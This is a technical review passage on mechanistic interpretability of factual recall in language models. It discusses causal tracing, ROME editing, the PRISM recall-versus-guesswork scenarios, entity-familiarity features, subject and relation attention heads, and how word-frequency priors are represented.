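Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a fact is where it is found, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They measured where each fact appeared to be with causal tracing, which hides the subject with noise and then restores clean activations. They then used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, to rewrite the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

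Edits were no more successful at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variance, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

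They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". On this view, an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. Hochman and colleagues offer the related explanation that the subject's vector has to go through several steps before the model can extract the answer, so an edit can work by changing one of those steps, wherever the fact is stored. This fits their patching results, but they haven't tested it by editing facts along the paths they found.

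Yao and colleagues examined a case where ROME edited a model to answer "Intel" to a question about a controller. Before the edit, head L15H3 copied the word "controller" from the prompt. Afterwards it copied "Intel" from the same position, so the edit seems to have added a strong signal at the subject that an existing head picked up. The edited model also tended to name Intel as the creator of Windows Server. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

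### What "sparse" can mean

How sparse a circuit is depends on what researchers count. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. That is about 2% of the model's 700 heads and MLP layers, but 14 of the 17 are MLP layers, which contain half of the model's MLP neurons because it has only 28 such layers. Edge counts can mislead in the same way. In GPT-2 small, 715 edges are about 2% of the connections but more than enough to involve every head and MLP layer.

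The circuit for recalling capitals can fairly be called sparse in the sense that a small share of the connections carries most of the information that distinguishes one country from another while the rest of the network runs on a similar prompt. Many other sets of connections might work equally well, and this sparsity gives little reason to expect that removing whole heads or MLP layers would delete the model's recall of capitals and leave its priors intact.

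Single neurons are a more precise target, but interventions on them may not transfer to new facts as required. If neurons recur as little across capitals as they did across examples in Li and Subramani's tasks, ablating the neurons that matter for France's capital would leave most of those that matter for Nigeria's in place.

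## Does a model use different components when it guesses?

Researchers usually look for recall circuits in prompts that the model completes correctly, but some of those answers may be guesses. Saynova and colleagues checked how many of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct CounterFact completions might be guesses.

The researchers flagged 510 items as possible cases of bias: 335 because of the prompt, 155 because of the subject's name and 20 because of both. To test for prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word like "he" or "it" and checked whether the model's ten most likely tokens still included the original answer. To test for name bias, they asked the model which city or country the name was common in and again checked the top ten. They also judged that GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the items, because few people had viewed the subjects' Wikipedia pages. Of these, 172 also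 had a bias flag. Only about 478 of the 1,209 items had a popular subject and no flag.

A flag means that the model could have reached the answer without the fact, but it may still have used the fact. The name test is especially imprecise because it uses the full name. A model might answer "Poland" for the footballer Robert Lewandowski because it has stored facts about him, rather than because his name sounds Polish.

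The prompt-bias flags have some independent support. When the researchers added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, flagged items tended to lose a smaller share of the answer's probability (a rank correlation of −0.41). The noise raised the probability in 22 items, 18 of which had a prompt-bias flag. Another 37 items lost less than 40% of the probability. Some of these prompts gave the answer away, such as one ending in "professionally plays the sport of ice".

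### Sorting predictions into four scenarios

To study guesses separately, Saynova and colleagues built a dataset called PRISM for each of three models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They sorted predictions by three criteria:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt states a subject and a relation, and the predicted token is of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". This excludes words like "the".
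2. **Confidence.** The same token is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, such as "was born in" and "is originally from".
3. **No heuristics.** The subject is popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact, and neither the prompt, the subject's name nor any overlap between the name and the answer suggests the prediction.

These criteria define four scenarios. The examples come from GPT-2 XL.

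| Scenario | Subjects | Agreement across paraphrases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | Not tested | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure | One paraphrase only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented | At least five | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
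| Exact recall | Real and popular | At least five | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Generic language modelling isolates the generic-continuation prior fairly well. The heuristics scenario combines the relation prior with surface cues. It uses invented subjects because a model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist.

Guesswork is harder to attribute to one kind of prior. The researchers didn't apply the bias filters to guesses, so some probably come from surface cues too. For example, Llama 2 7B completed "Jean Trembley originated from" with "France", although the correct answer was Geneva.

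### How the scenarios differ inside the model

Saynova and colleagues first repeated causal tracing on 1,000 predictions from each scenario. Confident predictions have more probability to lose and regain, so they can dominate an average. To give every prediction equal weight, the researchers divided each gain by the amount that the noise had taken away:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

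Here each $P$ is the probability of the predicted token, and the researchers capped the result at −1 and 1.

Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues found in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the prompt's last position had the largest effects. No position stood out for heuristics, though the subject's last token had a somewhat larger effect than it did for generic text. The two Llama models gave similar results.

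The researchers then repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout, blocking attention in nine layers at a time. The table lists the largest drops in the predicted token's probability for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

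Saynova and colleagues suggest that Geva and colleagues' figures, including the drop of up to 60% from blocking the subject, average over recall and guesswork. Nearly all PRISM prompts begin with the subject, and blocking a prompt's first token can do damage by itself. That can't explain the 80% drop for recall, because the drop was only 7% for the generic sentences, which also begin with the subject.

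Blocking the subject damages recall far more than generic text, while blocking the other words damages generic text at least as much as recall. This is close to a double dissociation, but between sources of information rather than between components. After "enjoyed success in", the word "the" depends mainly on "in", whichever components compute it. The same heads and MLP layers could handle both recall and generic text, and neither causal tracing nor attention knockout, as used here, tests single heads.

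In the heuristics row, blocking the subject raised the answer's probability when the prompt alone suggested the answer, which makes sense if the subject was only interfering with that prediction. The puzzling result is that when the name suggested the answer, blocking the name lowered the probability only slightly, even though it should have removed the clue. The name may influence the last position through so many layers that blocking nine at a time leaves enough of that influence intact. The influence may also pass through intermediate words such as "citizen". Saynova and colleagues don't explain why these effects are small.

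The researchers also used the logit lens to find where the predicted token first became the top-ranked token. It ranked first more often in exact recall than in Geva and colleagues' CounterFact experiments. For generic text and heuristics, it ranked first mainly in the outputs of late MLP layers at the last position. For guesses, it seldom ranked first in any single layer's output, although it was often in the top ten. The researchers hypothesize that late MLP layers then raise its probability, using information about both the subject and the relation.

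### What a mixture looks like

In another test, Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses. The peak at the subject's last token reappeared, although 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that don't clearly show it. They argue that an average can support a conclusion that is wrong for most of the prompts, but they don't claim that Meng and colleagues' data contained such a mixture.

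If a third of the prompts have a tall peak at one position and the rest are roughly flat there, the average still has a peak about a third as tall. Without normalisation, prompts with confident recall contribute even more to the average. A circuit study that reports only averages over correct answers therefore can't show that most of those answers came from the same mechanism.

The researchers trained a small neural network to identify the scenario behind each individual prediction from causal tracing results. Its inputs were the effects at every layer for the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. It classified 72–78% of held-out examples correctly, depending on the language model, compared with 25% by chance.

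Generic text was the easiest to recognise. In GPT-2 XL, the classifier correctly identified 227 of 250 generic examples, 180 of 250 examples of recall and 138 of 250 guesses. It labelled 52 of the recall examples as heuristics. Its accuracy across the three fact-completion scenarios was about 67%. That figure may be too high, because the 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts. Unless the researchers kept all paraphrases of a fact in the same split, the test set would have included facts from the training set.

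### What else could explain the differences?

The bias filters miss many guesses. While selecting the heuristics examples, Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 confident predictions by GPT-2 XL that no filter had flagged. The subjects were invented, so memory of the facts can't explain these predictions. Some have an obvious source in the subject's name. The model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec. More than half of the 1,771 predictions (938) were about which country a city is the capital of, a relation that had no name filter.

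The recall examples must also include prompts that a model could answer from the subject's name alone. One of the paper's examples is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so a model could give this answer without having stored anything about the music genre. Requiring subjects to be popular reduces the problem but can't remove it, because popular subjects can have revealing names too.

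Differences in confidence are another possible explanation. Guesswork has low agreement across paraphrases by definition, and Saynova and colleagues left out predictions that appeared for two, three or four paraphrases. Their main causal tracing results also use the predictions with the highest probabilities. When they repeated the analysis with low-probability predictions, late layers at the last position had larger effects. Large effects there may therefore indicate low confidence in general rather than guessing in particular. The researchers acknowledge that either their measure of confidence needs work or models may process likely and unlikely predictions differently.

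The most serious alternative explanation is familiarity with the subject. Exact recall is the only scenario chosen to have popular subjects, so its peak could come from processing a familiar name, whether or not the model retrieves the particular fact.

Invented names are unfamiliar as wholes. The PRISM researchers checked only that no Wikidata entry had exactly the same name, but *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) counted how often a different set of invented names appeared in the Pile, a public training dataset. The median count was 0–2, depending on the relation, compared with 112–1,989 for real names.

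In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. Invented names tended to have shorter embedding vectors, and vector length alone separated real from invented names with 83% accuracy, even before the first layer. If GPT-2 XL is similar, the noise in causal tracing would distort invented names more than real ones, making the scenarios harder to compare.

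Odd spelling alone doesn't explain the difference. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5–11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. It measured how strongly activity in an MLP layer was concentrated in a few neurons. The score for this measure is the chance that it correctly ranks a random famous name against a random other name (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.95–1.00 for famous against invented names and 0.96–1.00 for famous against real but obscure ones. For athletes, the number of tokens in the name scored at most 0.68.

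A model may recognize a name without having stored facts about the person, though. In Brzezinka's tests, the smallest model distinguished famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. But under strict grading, there were no athletes among the 42 famous ones that it described correctly all five times, while the largest model did so for 19. With a more lenient grader, the counts were 6 and 33. The internal sign of familiarity was close to its maximum in every model, but larger models were much better at stating correct facts.

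### The same heads, turned down

Familiarity with a subject might change how a model processes it without the model having separate components for guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism of this kind in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

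Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The best worked across basketball players, films, songs and cities. One was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan". These features were clearest in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, where the model also retrieves facts.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. The unknown-entity feature also reduced the extraction heads' attention to the subject.

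This would account for much of the PRISM pattern. With an invented name, the extraction heads would attend less to the subject, so blocking that attention would change little. The model would then guess from what remains at the last position, which is the relation and whatever the late MLP layers add. This is roughly where Saynova and colleagues locate heuristics. It is speculation that the same heads behave this way in GPT-2 XL or Llama 2, although Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, with weaker effects.

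Not every internal sign of an unknown name has such effects. Galeone and colleagues found another feature, in layer 22 of the same small Gemma model, that was active on 88% of invented names and no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times produced no additional refusals. A classifier that distinguishes recall from guessing may therefore rely on a difference that does not affect the answer.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

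PRISM has no scenario in which a model gives a confident but false answer about a popular subject. Such cases would help separate familiarity with the subject from retrieval of the right fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected many of them. In their hypothetical example, a model correctly says that Barack Obama studied in Chicago and wrongly says that he was born there. Both answers could come from the same association between Obama and Chicago.

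The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, another open model, for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. These are hard to guess, so a correct answer is better evidence of recall than a correct answer about citizenship. They sorted the wrong answers into two groups by how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention to the subject. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

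| Measure | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers, least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers, most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Similarity of last-position vectors within the group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| How well a classifier separates them from correct answers (0.5 is chance) | – | 0.69 | 0.93 |

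Unassociated errors seem to come from a relation prior. The prompt largely determines the vector at the last position, so the vectors are similar whoever the subject is. The model also spreads its probability over many possible names. Associated errors resemble correct answers on nearly every measure.

Some of this resemblance follows from the method. An error is labelled associated only if it depends on attention to the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does, so blocking this attention should affect associated errors and correct answers similarly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to evidence that doesn't come directly from the labelling. Corrupting the vectors at the subject's tokens, or at the last position, also affected both groups similarly. The subject vectors were about the same length in both groups, while those for unassociated errors were about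 5% shorter in the middle layers.

The resemblance also affected refusal training. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones, apparently because those errors had no common feature that the model could learn.

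The study doesn't show that co-occurrence caused the associated errors, because the researchers didn't count how often the names appeared together in the training text. A model that names someone's brother as his father may instead have retrieved a true fact for the wrong relation. In either case, strong dependence on the subject shows only that the model is using something it has stored about the subject. PRISM's recall pattern is therefore good evidence against a pure relation prior but weak evidence against co-occurrence.

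The score of 0.69 is also above chance, so the internal states of the two groups differ. The difference may reflect the stored relation behind the correct answers, or something irrelevant, such as which of the four questions each group answers.

In late layers, the vector at the last position matches the answer a model gives more closely than it matches the true answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors from every question where the model gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 94% of test questions had vectors nearest to the average for the answer the model had given. When Rana grouped the vectors by true answer instead, 75% were nearest to the average for the true answer.

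These averages also affect the output. Shifting the late-layer vector of a wrongly answered question by the difference between the averages for the right and wrong answers corrected 83–97% of errors, depending on the model. Random shifts of the same size corrected only 2–4%. A shift from "Chile" to "Argentina" changes the answer however the model reached it, so recall and guessing probably share this late stage.

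In many of the errors, the right answer was also a strong candidate. In Llama 3.1 8B, 60% of errors were on questions that the model answered correctly as multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. In these cases, the average for the right answer was typically the nearest or second nearest to the question's vector as soon as the answer became readable, about halfway through the network. The mechanism behind a wrong answer may therefore differ little from recall, with a small difference in strength deciding which of two candidates comes first. Rana drew subjects from three bands of popularity but didn't compare them, so the results don't show whether these errors are mainly about famous subjects, as Cheang and colleagues' associated errors are.

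## Can the contribution of the relation be split from that of the subject?

When the subject is unfamiliar, a model's guess seems to depend mostly on the relation, which presumably also contributes when the subject is familiar. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much the subject and the relation each contribute to a correct answer, and found that the model often produces the answer by simply adding their contributions.

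### Splitting a head's output by the token it reads

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its direct logit attribution score is a sum over them too:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i \cdot u_o = \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \cdot u_o \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \cdot u_o \;+\; \text{rest}$$

Here $i$ is the last position and $u_o$ is the unembedding vector of a candidate object $o$. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the first sum is what the head adds to the logit of "Italy" by attending to "The Colosseum", and the second is what it adds by attending to "is in the country of".

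Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations. They kept prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually came first. They sorted the heads separately for each relation. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens do. In a relation head, the reverse is true, and the remaining heads are mixed.

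Subject heads write much the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Head L17H2 promotes a broader range of attributes, such as "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum. L16H20 is a subject head for sports, and it carried the athlete's sport in Google DeepMind's study of the same model.

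Relation heads promote many objects that fit the relation, not the correct one in particular. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head ranks "England" and "Netherlands" above "France". The MLP layers at the last position do something similar, as MLP10 seems to do in GPT-2 small.

When components that work against the right answer are left out, subject heads supply 18% of its logit (measured relative to the average token's logit), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. Similar mechanisms appeared in a brief look at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

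### How two wrong rankings give a right answer

| Candidate (invented numbers) | Added from "France" | Added from "has the capital city of" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| French | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| London | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The subject alone would give "French" and the relation alone would give "London", but the model outputs "Paris" because it is the only candidate that both support. After the softmax, a lead of 3 logits makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as either rival, so also promoting some wrong answers has little effect on the output.

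Measurements from one mixed head, L22H15, show the same thing on a small scale. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's sport, the relation's tokens add 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The subject's tokens add more to "basketball" than to "games", so "basketball" finishes with the higher total, 1.43 to 1.35.

This mechanism can favor a well-known but wrong answer, which matters for the distinction between recall and priors. Suppose that "Nigeria" adds 4 to the scores of both Abuja and Lagos, while the request for a capital adds 2 to Abuja and 4 to the better-known Lagos. Lagos then scores 8 and Abuja 6. Lagos is a city associated with Nigeria, but adding those two associations doesn't produce the fact that Abuja is the capital. In its simplest form, additive recall is a co-occurrence plus a relation prior. Kang and Choi's co-occurrence baseline, which matched GPT-J's accuracy,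 worked in much the same way.

Whether Pythia does better than this depends on how specific its subject heads are. If the vector at "Nigeria" marks Abuja as the capital, a head could pick out Abuja but not Lagos. The dataset isn't a strong test of this. It includes Brazil, whose capital is not its largest city, but an answer counted as correct if it was in the top ten.

### How close relation heads come to a relation prior

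A component that holds only the relation prior should work equally well with another subject's activations. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. For sports, performance did not fall on average. For countries, the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. The relation heads in this model therefore carry very little information about the subject.

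This comes closest to a split between components. Relation heads and MLP layers would supply the relation prior, and subject heads would supply most of the log ratio, which is the boost from naming the subject.

The relation heads promote a broader set of words than the relation allows. When the prompt is about England's capital, the most important relation head promotes Mumbai, Chicago and Philadelphia along with London and Paris, so it seems to represent cities, not capitals. More oddly, when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower's country, the combined output of the MLP layers ranks "Niger" first and the opening of "Burkina Faso" second, although a prior learned from word counts should favour large, much-discussed countries. The model's overall relation prior is probably the sum of several contributions, none of which resembles it alone.

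The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits, which prevents later components from compensating. The table shows how much the loss on the right answer rose.

| Group removed | Capital | Sport | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 67% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 206% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 91% | 346% | 375% |
| MLP layers | 223% | 483% | 207% |

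For capitals, removing the relation heads lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 24% to 1.3%, while removing the subject heads lowered it only to about 9%. So for this relation, the heads thought to carry the prior matter more for correct answers than the heads thought to carry the facts. For a food's main nutrient, however, the subject heads mattered far more (191% against 11%).

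These ablations don't establish a double dissociation. The loss depends only on the right answer's probability, which can fall because any other token in the vocabulary became more likely. Without the relation heads, "Nigerian" could become more likely than both "Abuja" and "Lagos", and the loss would rise even if the model still gave "Abuja" a higher probability than "Lagos". A proper test would measure, after each ablation, the probabilities of wrong answers that fit the subject and of wrong answers that fit the relation.

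### Where the two sources mix

The formula can split the output of mixed heads too, but the token a head attends to may not be where the information came from. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" comes after the name and can attend to it. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head L26H6 attends only to the relation's tokens, yet it promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every subject. The clean relation heads found in the smaller model may therefore become less common as models grow.

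The subject's contribution also seems to carry information about the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expressed, using head outputs from four Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was about 90% with the whole outputs and about 65% with only the part that the heads read from the subject's last token, compared with 20% by chance. The relation may change how strongly each head attends to the subject, or the subject may narrow down the possible relations, since only people have spouses. The prompts also showed the whole text with blanks before the model filled them in, so the subject's vector could already contain information about the relation.

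Because information about the subject and the relation is mixed at both positions, editing a fact at either one can change other facts. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British. Because the edit acted at the subject's tokens, it also produced answers related to Britain when the question was about his wife. Editing at the prompt's last token instead largely avoided this, but without an extra constraint it altered the same relation for other people. Neither position holds the fact in isolation, since the model uses the subject's tokens for every relation of that subject and the last token for every subject of that relation.

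Recall may also need the relation for more than adding logits. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) found that the last position in Mistral 7B carries only relation information in layers 4–15, and that subject information appears after that. They then moved this early state between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the currency of Spain. They overwrote the second prompt's last-position states with those from the first, up to a chosen layer. When they stopped somewhere in layers 9–17, the model gave the equivalent of "Madrid" in 88.3% of cases and "Paris" in 3.5%. When they continued past layer 17, it gave the equivalent of "Madrid" in 3.3% and "Paris" in 94.1%.

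Researchers can separate a relation signal from the subject, but deleting it would remove both the request for a capital and any bias toward famous capitals. The transplant doesn't show whether the signal promotes all capitals, as in the additive account, or determines which attributes later heads read from "Spain". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes recall in the second way, with the relation selecting from the enriched subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the request in an interpretable way, all of them for facts about countries. Niwa and colleagues, however, found that such heads matter a great deal for facts that depend on the year.

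The separation by layer isn't universal either. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall in several languages, found that blocking the subject and blocking the relation hurt performance in the same layers (10–20).

### Subtracting a prompt that has no subject

If the relation prior can't be cut out component by component, researchers can still estimate it and take it away at the end. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, run the prompt twice, once normally and once with a meaningless token in place of the subject. They subtract the second final-layer vector from the first:

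$$\tilde{V} = V_{\text{with subject}} - V_{\text{without subject}}$$

They then convert the result to logits and choose the best answer from a list of candidates of the right type. For example, when the phrase "is affiliated with the ... religion" has no subject, BERT gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answers "Christian" when the subject is Albanians. After the subtraction, it answers "Muslim", which matches the dataset.

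The table gives accuracy before and after the subtraction, for handwritten prompts, on LAMA and on the balanced dataset that Cao and colleagues built.

| Model | Balanced dataset | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.0% → 24.2% | 37.1% → 32.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 20.1% → 24.0% | 36.4% → 30.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% → 31.9% | 51.9% → 48.4% |

A relation prior helps when common answers are usually right, as they are on LAMA, so subtracting it should lower accuracy there and raise it on the balanced dataset, and it does. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method corrects inflated scores on LAMA. As support, they show that the subtraction improves accuracy on LAMA too once they remove the questions whose answers the prompt already favoured. But the prior helps on those questions, so removing them was bound to make the subtraction look better. The modest gain on the balanced dataset is more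 informative. BERT-base still gets three-quarters of the balanced questions wrong, so the relation prior explains at most a small part of its errors.

The bias also depends on the prompt's wording. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports that prompts optimised by training favour particular objects even more than handwritten ones do. With one type of optimised prompt, BERT-base's score on LAMA fell by 15.6 points after Xu and colleagues' subtraction.

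Subtracting the vectors acts on the representation, but we learn little from it about how the network is organised. The step from the final vector to the logits is linear, so the subtraction ranks candidates almost as the log ratio would. It would work equally well if every component mixed facts and priors.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies a related subtraction to individual heads, to find those that retrieve an answer from a passage in the prompt. It compares what a head adds to the answer's logit from that passage with what it adds from other positions. Any contribution that is equal at every position, such as a token-frequency prior, cancels out. A relation prior might not cancel, because it comes from particular words.

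### Neurons that respond to a relation

MLP neurons are a finer unit than attention heads, and some seem specific to a relation instead of a subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation (such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:") from prompts about others (such as a question about someone's father). They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero, which is less than 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model.

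The test used 50 facts per relation, about subjects that weren't used to choose the neurons. Zeroing the chosen neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The intervention therefore transfers to unseen subjects, which is one requirement for a real separation. Zeroing the same neurons in the 7B model also lowered accuracy for most relations in the five other languages tested, so the effect isn't just a response to English wording.

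The neurons are less specific to their relation. Zeroing the neurons for an athlete's sport also damaged answers about the athlete's playing position, and zeroing those for a person's father affected answers about the mother. Sometimes zeroing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, average accuracy on other relations stayed fairly stable until somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons were zeroed.

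Accuracy alone can't show whether these neurons supply a relation prior or the signal that recall needs, because all wrong answers lower it equally. If the model names the wrong chief executive after the ablation, it still has the prior but can't recall the fact, whereas if it names a city, it is no longer using the relation.

The models also still recalled many facts, and accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one model. The facts they still recalled generally had their subject and object mentioned together in more documents in a public text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that models memorise frequent facts more robustly. On the additive account, a strong contribution from the subject could keep the right answer ranked first even after the relation's contribution had weakened. A frequent object could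 also stay ranked first partly because its name is a common word.

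## Where does the frequency of words enter the prediction?

Some of a model's preferences don't depend on the prompt. A model with no information about the context would do best to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found that translation models do roughly this early in training, whatever the sentence. A fully trained model still has to represent how common each token is. This token-frequency prior could sit in one component or be spread over many.

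### A bias made from word counts

Many networks end by adding a separate number $b_w$, called a bias, to each token's logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = h \cdot u_w + b_w$$

Here $h$ is the final vector and $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector. The bias is the same for every prompt, so it can't hold facts about France or Nigeria, but it can hold frequencies. Meister and colleagues set each $b_w$ to the logarithm of the token's frequency before training began. Because the softmax turns sums of logits into products, this gives

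$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto e^{h \cdot u_w} \times \mathrm{freq}(w)$$

The rest of the network then only has to learn how much the context raises or lowers each token's probability relative to its frequency. That quantity is a log ratio like the one for Abuja and Lagos, with token frequency in place of the relation prior.

On five of six translation datasets, the models with this bias did at least as well as models with no bias or a bias that started at zero. They also improved faster early in training on five of the six.

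To test whether the bias had taken over the effects of frequency, the researchers compared how common each correct token was with the probability the model gave it. Ordinary models gave common tokens higher probabilities, with or without the bias. In the models that started from word counts, removing the bias appeared to reverse the trend. This reversal is limited evidence, because the bias hardly changed during training, so removing it subtracts each token's log frequency from its logit and penalises common tokens most. The translation scores are better evidence, because if the rest of the network had also learned the full effect of frequency, the model would have counted it twice and predicted common words too often.

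An output bias that started at zero also hardly changed during training, so ordinary translation models must represent word frequency somewhere else. GPT-2 has no such bias.

### The last normalisation step

GPT-2 does have something similar just before the unembedding. After rescaling the final vector, the model adds a learned vector $b$, which is the same for every prompt and so adds a fixed amount $b \cdot u_w$ to each token's logit. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between these amounts and token frequency in GPT-2 small.

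The table shows the effect of removing the vector. The first measure is the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the token frequencies in its training text, which is zero if the two are identical. The second is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human-written text better.

| Model | KL divergence: intact → removed | Perplexity: intact → removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 → 0.83 | 19.4 → 65.9 |
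| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 → 0.34 | 14.6 → 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 → 0.17 | 12.7 → 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 → 0.17 | 11.4 → 12.1 |

GPT-2 small depends heavily on this vector. In GPT-2 XL, the vector still correlates with frequency (0.70), but removing it makes little difference, so the larger model must get most of its frequency information elsewhere.

In GPT-2 XL, reducing the vector to 70% of its strength made generated text slightly more varied and raised perplexity only from 11.4 to 11.5. Reducing it too far produced more proper nouns but also more repetition and ungrammatical text, especially in the smaller models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that models can "more or less isolate word frequency knowledge" from their other abilities, but they didn't test factual recall.

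Llama models have no such vector in their final normalisation, so other components must write any fixed preference for common tokens into the residual stream. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens, the corrected version of the logit lens, to Pythia-6.9B as it read Wikipedia text. After layer 1, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% of final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early guesses. Words like "the" typically first became the top prediction around layer 5, whereas correct one-token answers to factual questions did so around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B.

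The apparent preference for common words in early layers could come from the lens rather than the model. The lens has a fixed vector of its own and is trained to match the model's final output. If an early vector contains little information about the next word, the lens does best by predicting from token frequencies. When the researchers retrained the lens with a thousandth as many updates for the most frequent token, that token still dominated the early-layer predictions. This makes a bias in the lens less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses these early guesses.

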